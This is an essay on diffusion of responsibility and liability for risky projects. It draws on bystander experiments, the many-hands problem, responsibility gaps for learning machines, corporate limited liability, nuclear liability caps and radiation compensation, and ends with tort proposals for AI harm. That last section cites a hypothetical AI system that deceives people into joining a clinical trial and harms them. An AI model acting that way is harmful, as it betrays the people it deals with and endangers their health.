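A chief executive's signature shows who takes responsibility for a company's accounts, but no single signature does this for the release of the mosquito. Scientists edited the insect, a laboratory tested it, nine directors voted for the release, officials in Avara granted a permit, and a contractor sent a technician to the river. If the fish die, people may say that responsibility was diffused, by which they may mean that everyone involved felt less responsible than they would have felt alone, that outsiders blame each of them less, or that none of them is responsible. Only the last would excuse anyone, because people can feel innocent and escape blame while being entirely at fault.

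### Feeling less responsible

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none had tried to help. Later researchers have questioned this account, but the report led the psychologists Darley and Latané to suspect that the number of witnesses partly explained why nobody helped. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had students discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. One of the voices was a recording of a man who said he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help. The students' response depended on how many other people they thought were listening.

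| Other listeners | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought the other listeners weakened each student's sense of responsibility. They also suggested that a student in a group could expect less of the blame, or assume that someone else was already helping. The experiment recorded what people did, so it cannot easily separate these explanations. The students said the other listeners had made no difference to them.

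A victim needs somebody to help, no matter who. If each of five listeners independently has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. For two listeners with a 62% chance each, it is 86%, and for a lone listener 85%. The larger number of listeners almost exactly made up for each person's lower chance of reporting, although help came later.

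Evidence from street cameras is more reassuring. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most people still stood by. The bystanders could see the conflict and one another, whereas a laboratory assistant who notices something odd about the fish may not know whether anyone else has noticed.

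In some groups, one person is enough to cause harm. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered students in Bonn €10 if they agreed to the gassing of a healthy young mouse. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, but the students learned this only afterwards.) When each student decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Other students decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone in the group took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of students took it, and every mouse died.

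Suppose a student would pay €40 to save eight mice. If the decision were hers alone, she would turn down €10 to kill them. In a group, her refusal saves them only if the other seven students also refuse. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of that, refusing is worth €8 to her, so she takes the €10. The results fit this reasoning, because students who thought their own choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. Some refused it even though they were certain that refusing would save no mice.

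Diffusion of responsibility explains only a little of the difference between 46% of the mice dying and all of them dying. If the students in groups had been as willing to take the money as those who decided alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%, so the mice were almost certain to die under a rule that let any one student kill them. A mosquito would also be almost certain to be released if any of eight equally willing companies could release it without the others' agreement.

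In a second experiment, students chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When they chose one after another, almost nobody donated after learning that someone before them had kept the money. Falk and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "replacement logic". They quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. Fastow said Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this was no more an excuse than a murderer's claim that someone else would have killed the victim.

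### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult for outsiders to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming either whoever is in charge or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each person caused, what they knew and what else they could have done.

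Blaming the person in charge can protect others who were responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends. Inquiries that blame nobody have a similar effect. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have torn the commission apart. In its report, the commission cited a "failure of imagination" and complained that "information was not shared". As Thompson points out, readers could not tell who had failed to share the information, or whose job needed to change.

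Even when no one person caused all of a harm, investigators can often identify who made a particular decision or neglected a precaution. No individual caused all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but investigators could still ask who had neglected the usual precautions at the well. There may be no good answer to who killed the fish in Corland, but the company's records show who decided not to test the edited larvae on them.

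The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought that modern institutions produce this problem even when everyone follows the rules. He called it "organised irresponsibility". Each institution has authority over part of a hazard, but nobody can hold any of them responsible for the result. One of his examples was a Bavarian glass factory whose chimneys visibly deposited lead and arsenic on a town. The judge offered to drop the case in return for a modest fine, partly because three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants. In the mosquito case, the laboratory might be qualified to judge whether the insects pass on the edited gene, and Avara's ministry whether they reduce malaria. If nobody is responsible for considering a river in Corland, each institution can show that it did its job even if the river is harmed.

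Sometimes it is clear who made a decision, but the people it harms cannot reach the decision-maker. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", in which an organisation hands decisions to a rule book or a computer system and leaves the people affected with nobody who can change the result. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant cannot restore the seat and may have no way to pass the complaint to whoever set the policy. Large organisations need rules because managers cannot consider every case. But if complaints never reach the people who write the rules, those people are not held to account for them and do not learn what is wrong.

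### The nearest person takes the blame

The blame for a failure may also fall mostly on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

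One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

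The operators made mistakes, and newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers and designers also contributed to the accident. The managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. To save time and money, they had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The designers had built a control room that did not show the operators what they needed to know. A presidential commission recognised these wider problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

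A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert while the car drove itself, a task people are known to do badly.

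Operators may blame themselves too. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who work with AI systems take more than their share of the blame for failures but share the credit for successes with the team. If this is common, the technician who opened the cages may feel very guilty about the fish, while each director feels the decision was mostly someone else's.

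### Machines that nobody can predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. This differs from Three Mile Island, where some people were responsible even if the newspapers focused on the wrong ones. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products because they control how the products behave, but a machine that keeps learning may act in ways its manufacturer could not have foreseen. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes a definition under which a responsibility gap arises when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept the gap.

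Newer AI systems seem to make the problem worse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an autonomous system may have no human operator to hold responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an AI agent's action may result from a combination of its developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text that the model itself generated and messages from other agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability in groups of humans and AI agents is impossible under certain formal conditions. How much this matters in practice depends on whether organisations can avoid those conditions by keeping more control over their agents.

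Matthias's argument is more convincing about the machine's individual actions than about the decision to use it. Someone who frees an animal of an unknown species in a town can predict that it may bite somebody, even without knowing whom. Similarly, the mosquito company's directors cannot predict in detail how its insects will breed and spread, but they could easily have found out that fish in the region eat mosquito larvae. They would be to blame for ignoring that danger even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how the fish would die. A gap in responsibility remains only when the decision-makers could not reasonably have anticipated even the general kind of harm.

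### Groups in which nobody could have prevented the harm

Groups of people can leave a gap in responsibility, often called a responsibility void by philosophers, even when no machine is involved. Whether a void exists depends on what responsibility requires. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a strict test, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have done something that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In the paper's example, 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories on its bank dump all the pollutant they have at the same time.

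| Factory A dumps | Factory B dumps | Who could have guaranteed the fish's survival? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | Only A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B, each acting alone |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

If each factory dumps 20 kg, neither is responsible by this test. That is hard to believe, because each dumped more than enough to kill the fish and escapes responsibility only because the other did the same. The test comes from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, which Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 in order to reject it. In cases like those he described, a man commits a murder for his own reasons, unaware that a hidden controller would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He could not have avoided the murder, but he seems as guilty as any other murderer.

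Rules for making decisions can create a responsibility void, in which nobody had a sure way to prevent the harm. This doesn't prove that everyone is blameless. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) considers a case in which the board refuses and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board.

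Jiang and Naumov define second-order responsibility as responsibility for a void, meaning a case where nobody is responsible. The board has this responsibility because, if it had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner and would have been responsible for refusing. If nobody has second-order responsibility either, someone may be responsible for that void, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that this process always leads to at least one responsible person when people each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what those before them did. In their examples, that person often acted early, while it was still possible to leave a later person clearly responsible.

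Voids would not arise if one person always had the power to decide. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure leaves no void only if, however events unfold, there is a point at which one person could guarantee either result. In their example, a dean can settle an unpopular question or pass it to a committee of three, which decides by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have, and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers mostly blamed the agent when a principal delegated, so they might well not have blamed the dean.

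### Holding the company responsible

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. Suppose the mosquito company's nine directors agree to release the insect only if it will stop malaria, spare the fish and make money, and they vote on each condition separately.

| | Will it stop malaria? | Will it spare the fish? | Will it make money? | Should the company release it? |
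|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three directors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three others | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The remaining three | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All nine directors think that the release would be a mistake, but the company approves it because each condition for release passes by six votes to three. Pettit thinks a company is fit to be held responsible if it can form its own judgements in this way, understand the reasons for and against its actions, and act on them. He also worried that if companies could not be held responsible, people could set one up to escape blame. Christian List holds a similar view of group agents.

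Braham and van Hees (2009) think Pettit and Thompson give up on individual responsibility too quickly, because neither formally traces how each person's choices contributed to the outcome. In this example, each director voted yes on two conditions and accepted a procedure that could produce a decision nobody supported. Any of them could have asked for a final vote on the release itself. However, as Jiang and Naumov report, Braham and van Hees later proved that a procedure of this type must be a dictatorship if it never leaves a void and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

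Another difficulty is that any punishment of a company affects people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how anyone can hold a whole group responsible without being unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. A fine might lead the mosquito company to dismiss a laboratory cleaner and still pay its directors their full bonuses. Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible. There are good reasons to hold the company responsible as well as the directors, because it may be the only party that can pay for the fish, and it can change its procedures.

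### Whether shares of blame add up to one

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose measuring each person's responsibility by how close their choice came to being decisive. If a person's choice was a cause of the outcome, their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that choice decisive. If a board of directors votes 11–0, five other directors would have to switch sides before any one director's vote could change the result, so each director's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every vote on the winning side is already decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1.

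For the mosquito company's nine directors, the measure gives the following results.

| Vote for and against release | Others who would have to switch (k) | Responsibility of each supporter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 7–2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2⅓ |
| 8–1 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 9–0 | 4 | 1/5 | 1⅘ |

The degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1 in any of these cases. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that although a degree of responsibility lies between 0 and 1, it does not behave like a probability. The measure also differs from Jiang and Naumov's stricter test, which requires that a person could have been sure of preventing the outcome. If the directors vote 5–4 by simultaneous secret ballot, none of them passes that test. Chockler and Halpern start from the votes people actually cast, and on that basis each of the five supporters was decisive.

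Shares of compensation should add up to the whole. If the loss of the fish costs Corland $90 million, the fishermen should receive $90 million, however many people are responsible. One person's guilt, however, need not reduce another's, as with the hired killer and the person who pays for the murder. Thompson (2004) similarly says in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without their degrees of fault corresponding to shares of compensation. Individual faults may also seem to add up to less than the harm, as when several people's small, ordinary mistakes together destroy a river.

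Chockler and Halpern's shares do not have to add up to one, but they still fall as more people join in. Suppose the vote stands at 5–4 for release and the chair persuades the four opponents to support it. The chair's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/5, although the chair has now done more than anyone to bring about the release. The measure shows how close each director was to being decisive, which is only one factor in blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, and they acknowledge that moral judgements need both.

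They also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug, the degree of blame depends on whether one considers what the doctor knew or should have known. The same choice matters just as much in judging directors who never asked about the fish.

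### Whether diffusion excuses senior decision-makers

A director might say that the release would have gone ahead without their vote. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone in the same position, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce it. By this standard, each of the factories that dumped 20 kg is a cause of the fish's death. A technician who could not have stopped the release either has a somewhat better excuse if refusing would have meant losing their job. Directors can usually bear the consequences of refusing more easily.

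Senior people more often say they did not know, and in a large organisation this may be true. Thompson argues that they are still responsible for an employee's mistake if they should have expected mistakes of that kind, even if they did not foresee that particular one. If the mosquito company pays a bonus for every release on schedule, its directors should expect someone to rush the tests. Directors also decide who reports to them and what the reports cover, so they may be responsible for their own ignorance.

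This is one reason Thompson turns from responsibility for outcomes to responsibility for how an organisation works. People who know that a structure is dangerous, have the power to change it and fail to do so can be responsible for the harm that follows, even if many others made the final mistakes. The original designers may be hard to identify, or may have left years ago. Thompson therefore proposes giving particular people the duty to monitor and correct the structure, which involves more people but makes their duties clearer.

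Spreading responsibility over many people hides senior decision-makers but does not by itself excuse them. Some do have a good excuse. The nine directors who trusted the corrupt biologist, for example, are excused because they could not reasonably have known, and a lone owner who had trusted the same biologist would be excused for the same reason. Involving more people makes it more likely that some of them lack knowledge or control, and it also makes it easier for others to pretend that they lack it.

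Decision-makers whose roles are hidden can still be asked to explain their decisions, because accountability does not require proving first who is to blame. An inquiry in Corland could ask each director what they knew about the fish, who was supposed to tell them more, and why nobody had the job of stopping the release.

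## Liability and the incentive to take risks with other people's lives

An inquiry can reveal what the mosquito company's directors knew, but it does not make anyone pay for the fish. Part of the premise about separation is that decision-makers do not bear losses in proportion to the risks they impose. Many people also claim that this leads decision-makers to take more risk.

Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it, as the fishermen's lost income from the release does. If a court would make the company pay for the fish, the company has a financial reason to test the larvae on fish first. Liability can therefore compensate victims and deter carelessness, but a legal arrangement may do only one of these. A public fund could compensate the fishermen at no cost to the company, which would then have no financial reason to be careful.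 A fine paid to the treasury could deter the company, but the fishermen would receive none of the money.

### Harm greater than a company can pay

A court cannot collect more than a defendant owns. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way. So people may take up activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm, and may spend too little on making those activities safe. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then train its operators badly.

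Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm an accident would do, and A the company's assets. The best level of care for everyone minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that is concerned only with money and owns less than L minimises x + p(x)A instead. It stops spending when another dollar of care would save it less than a dollar. At that point another dollar would still prevent L/A dollars of expected harm, which is $3.33 for the person with $30,000.

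This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell shows that this gives the company a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a safety device costs $3 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, and the company owns $200 million. The device prevents $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it saves the company only $2 million, so the company doesn't install it. Under negligence the device frees the company from liability, which saves $4 million, so the company installs it. But a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may build more plants than it should.

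Moral hazard is a familiar problem in insurance, since a homeowner with fire insurance has less reason to buy an extinguisher. A company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause similarly has less reason to prevent it, because its victims would bear the remaining losses without having received a premium.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's victims normally cannot take their houses or other personal property. Without this protection, fewer people would invest in companies they do not run. Limited liability also allows a parent company to put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay, which reduces risk if the owners have money to lose and can control what the company does.

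### One project under several rules

Suppose a company owns $100 billion and is considering a project that will earn it $10 billion with a probability of 99% and cause $5 trillion of harm with a probability of 1%. If the harm occurs, the company loses everything it owns. It therefore expects a gain:

0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $100 billion = $8.9 billion.

Society as a whole, including the company, expects a loss:

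0.99 × $10 billion − 0.01 × $5,000 billion = −$40.1 billion.

Everyone other than the company expects to lose $49 billion, even after collecting whatever the company can pay.

| Rule | What the company expects | Does it go ahead? | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $9.9 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| Liability capped at $20 billion | $9.7 billion | Yes | 0.4% of the harm |
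| Full liability, company owns $100 billion | $8.9 billion | Yes | 2% of the harm |
| Full liability, company owns enough to pay | −$40.1 billion | No | All of it |
| Compulsory insurance for the whole harm | −$40.1 billion | No | All of it, if the insurer could pay |

Full liability does not stop the project, because the company would need about $990 billion of its own at stake before it would abandon the project. A liability cap below $100 billion makes the project slightly more attractive, but a higher cap makes no difference.

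Compulsory insurance works because the company has to pay for the risk in advance. A fair premium would be 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, and no company would pay that for a chance to earn $10 billion. Insurance can also make a project safer. Suppose $3 billion of safety work would reduce the chance of the catastrophe to 0.1%. That would prevent $45 billion of expected harm, but an uninsured company would not do the work because it would gain only about $1 billion, mostly by protecting its own assets. With compulsory insurance, the work would cut the premium from $50 billion to $5 billion. The company would then do the work and expect to earn about $2 billion, and the project would benefit society as a whole.

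This depends on the insurer being able to check that the company has done the safety work. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how often the utility inspects the plant or how well it trains its staff, the utility saves nothing on its premium by doing either properly. Without insurance, it would at least risk losing its own $200 million. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would make people careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe care and weaken it when they cannot.

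A law could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets before starting dangerous work. But a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage might have an expected accident cost of only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000.

The larger difficulty for the $10 billion project is that no insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim. If the law required only a $500 billion policy, the premium would be about $5 billion, and the company would still expect to gain almost $4 billion.

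All of these rules also require that someone survives to bring a claim and that a court exists to hear it. If the 1% outcome kills everyone, the company never pays damages under any rule. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this, even though the company pays the premium beforehand. An insurer that will never have to pay out for everyone's death has no reason to charge for that risk, and a competitor would undercut any insurer that did.

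### The American cap on nuclear liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 on the widespread assumption that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million after an accident. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share any further damages equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. Including the insurance, the maximum is about $16.3 billion per accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate victims further. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for new reactors to the end of 2065.

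The arrangement benefits victims because, after a severe release of radiation, the owner has to give up most of its legal defences and the money to pay claims already exists. During the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs altogether. No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance.

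A much worse accident could exhaust both layers. Damages to the public from the Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Victims might also have to wait, because owners have to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. For reactors smaller than 100 megawatts, the limit is only $560 million.

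The act does less to deter carelessness than to compensate victims. If a company's only reactor caused $90 billion of damage to the public, the company would pay at most $165.9 million of that, or less than 0.2%. Its insurance would also have been cheap, since the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy that hides the true cost of nuclear power, and these figures make that hard to dispute. Still, the owner would lose the reactor, which is worth far more than the insurance payment, and the NRC regulates safety directly. Because owners share the second layer, each also has some reason to worry about how the others run their plants.

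### Fallout from weapons tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than a hundred nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued the federal government over about 500 deaths and injuries they attributed to the fallout. A trial court heard 24 of the claims and found the government liable in nine, but the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine in *Allen v. United States* (1987).

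American law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but not over decisions that it leaves to officials' discretion, even if they abuse that discretion. The plaintiffs argued that this exception covered the decision to hold the tests but not the poor monitoring and inadequate warnings by officials at the site. The court held that it covered all of these. The court thought the plaintiffs were probably right that the government could have planned better, but said this was not enough to make the government liable. Judge McKay agreed with the result but complained in a separate opinion that the rule "the king can do no wrong" had survived the American Revolution. McKay listed failures that the trial court had found, including a decision not to test milk because testing might worry the public.

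In 1990 Congress apologised and created a compensation programme for people who had developed certain cancers after living downwind of the tests. The programme covered only some counties in Utah, Nevada and Arizona, leaving out Idaho, Montana and New Mexico, where the first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. In *RECA Assistance Available for Idaho Downwinders*, Senator Crapo says these places were left out because the science of the time did not recognise that fallout crosses state lines. This explanation seems too charitable, since Congress passed the law decades after the tests.

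The law lapsed in 2024, and the government stopped accepting new claims. In July 2025 Congress revived it and made people in New Mexico eligible for the first time, 80 years after the Trinity test (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). The new law also covers all of Utah and Idaho and some communities near nuclear waste from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. It raised the payment for people who lived downwind of nuclear tests from $50,000 to $100,000 (Roll Call, 2025, *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people*). By 17 November 2026 the Justice Department had received over 67,000 claims since July 2025, approved over 14,000, and awarded more than $1 billion under the revived law (Justice Department, 2026).

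Many people are still ineligible. Residents of Las Vegas and Montana cannot claim as downwinders, and Lohmann (2026) describes two campaigners in New Mexico whose prostate and bone cancers are not covered. The United States also tested bombs in the Marshall Islands, but the law excludes claims by Marshallese citizens that fall under a separate agreement between the two governments. New applicants have until 31 December 2027 (KTOO, *Compensation program for health damage from Alaska weapons tests is extended*, 2025).

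Congress's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) describes the payments as "partial restitution" for burdens that people bore "for the Nation as a whole". If the nuclear tests protected the whole country, it is fair for taxpayers to pay. But the officials who chose to hold the tests, or not to check the milk for radioactivity, paid nothing beyond their own taxes, and many died before the first cheque went out. The payments could not have made them more careful, because nobody had promised compensation when they made those decisions.

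### Does liability change what companies do?

The nuclear industry's behaviour is some evidence that it does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the industry still considers the cap a prerequisite for building any new American reactor. The industry has an obvious interest in saying this, but investors seem to agree. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026, in an article reproduced in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), that Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown at small reactors planned in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had assured them orally that they would not be, but the two sides had not settled this in writing, and the dispute was holding up the project.

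These examples concern whether people invest in dangerous projects. They do not show that a company runs a plant more carefully when it has more to lose. At Three Mile Island, managers kept the reactor running for weeks with a valve they knew was leaking, even though an accident could destroy the reactor. People may also respond to a penalty by avoiding blame instead of preventing harm, as many of the Zurich students did by delegating.

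The claim that limiting companies' losses encourages them to start risky projects is therefore better supported than the claim that it makes them run those projects less carefully. Shavell's model predicts both effects, but it assumes that people notice the incentive, estimate the risk correctly and care mainly about money.

### Decision-makers who share the danger

If a catastrophe would kill a company's directors along with everybody else, they may seem to have every reason to be careful already, since they would lose more than any lawsuit could take from them. This objection is serious because it applies where liability is weakest.

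Suppose a bus driver takes 40 sleeping passengers across a frozen lake, with a 1% chance that the ice will break and everyone will die. The driver gets a bonus for arriving early, while the passengers only save an hour. Each person values their own life at 100, the driver values the bonus at 5, and each passenger values the hour at 0.5.

| | Value of arriving early | Expected value of crossing | Highest risk worth accepting |
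|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 | About 4.8% |
| Each passenger | 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.505 | About 0.5% |

The driver gains from crossing, and each passenger loses. Together, the 41 people lose 16.25. The driver values life as much as the passengers do and faces the same danger, but will accept nearly ten times as much risk because the driver has more to gain.

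A driver who cares only about their own life will take the same risks however many passengers are in the car. Similarly, if a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a director who cares only about their own life will consider just their own 1% chance of dying, even though the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Few directors are this selfish, and most have family and friends they would not want to lose. But anyone who gives strangers' lives less weight than their own will still accept more risk than those strangers would.

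Suppose now that the driver gets no bonus and wants what the passengers want. They all face the same danger, but only the driver can inspect the ice, ask somebody who knows the lake or take the road. The passengers may also have a lower tolerance for danger. Drivers who think the ice is thick are more likely to cross, so passengers on the ice will tend to have an overconfident driver.

Competition weakens the protection further. If a director believes a rival will take the same risk anyway, refusing it would, in their view, give up the profit without making them much safer. The students in Bonn reasoned this way when they took money for the mice.

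Sharing the danger still limits the risks a driver will take. The sleeping passengers can't choose, but most of them would surely prefer a driver on the bus to one steering it from an office. In the example, the driver on the bus refuses to cross if the risk is above 4.8%, whereas a remote driver with the same bonus and no conscience would cross at any risk.

### Benefits that innovators do not capture

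Economists have a different objection to making innovators pay for all the harm they cause, which is that innovators receive only part of the benefit they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators since the Second World War had captured only 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, which is roughly the innovations' value to society minus the cost of producing them. The figure is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004). Suppose an innovation would create a surplus of $100 billion, of which its inventor would get $2.2 billion, but has a 5% chance of doing $60 billion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion, so an inventor who had to pay for it would expect to lose money and would give up. Society would then lose an expected net benefit of $97 billion.

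The objection can reverse the conclusion about the $10 billion project, which rested on the assumption that only the company would benefit. If the company's $10 billion were only 2.2% of the project's value, the total would be about $455 billion, and society would expect to gain about $400 billion after allowing for the possible harm. Society would gain on average if the company captured less than about a fifth of the value.

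Nordhaus's figure is an average, however, so it doesn't show that a particular dangerous project greatly benefits other people. Some projects mostly take customers from a rival. Adding up benefits and harms also ignores who gains and who dies, which was the problem with sending one repairman into a chemical factory to spare thousands of neighbours a small risk.

Even where the benefits are large, exempting a company from liability is a poor way to reward it. The exemption is worth most to the companies that impose the greatest risks, whether or not they do the most good. It also removes the company's reason to make the project safer. The $3 billion of safety work would prevent $45 billion of expected harm however valuable the project was, but an exempt company would not do it. It would be better for the government to require the company to insure the full risk, if any insurer could cover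 it, and to offer the company a prize of about $41 billion for success. The company would then be willing to go ahead, and would still have a reason to do the safety work, because that would reduce its premium. Governments are not always good at identifying valuable projects, so this argument is weaker when no one can estimate the benefits in advance.

### Liability for harm from AI

These disagreements have recently reappeared in debates about AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that regulation of the most advanced systems is so weak that tort law, under which people sue for harm, will largely govern them until that changes. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the difficulty is that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

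Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would apply strict liability and award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part, causing a hundred of them $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred victims, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer who could not persuade an insurer or investors to cover the risk could not release the system.

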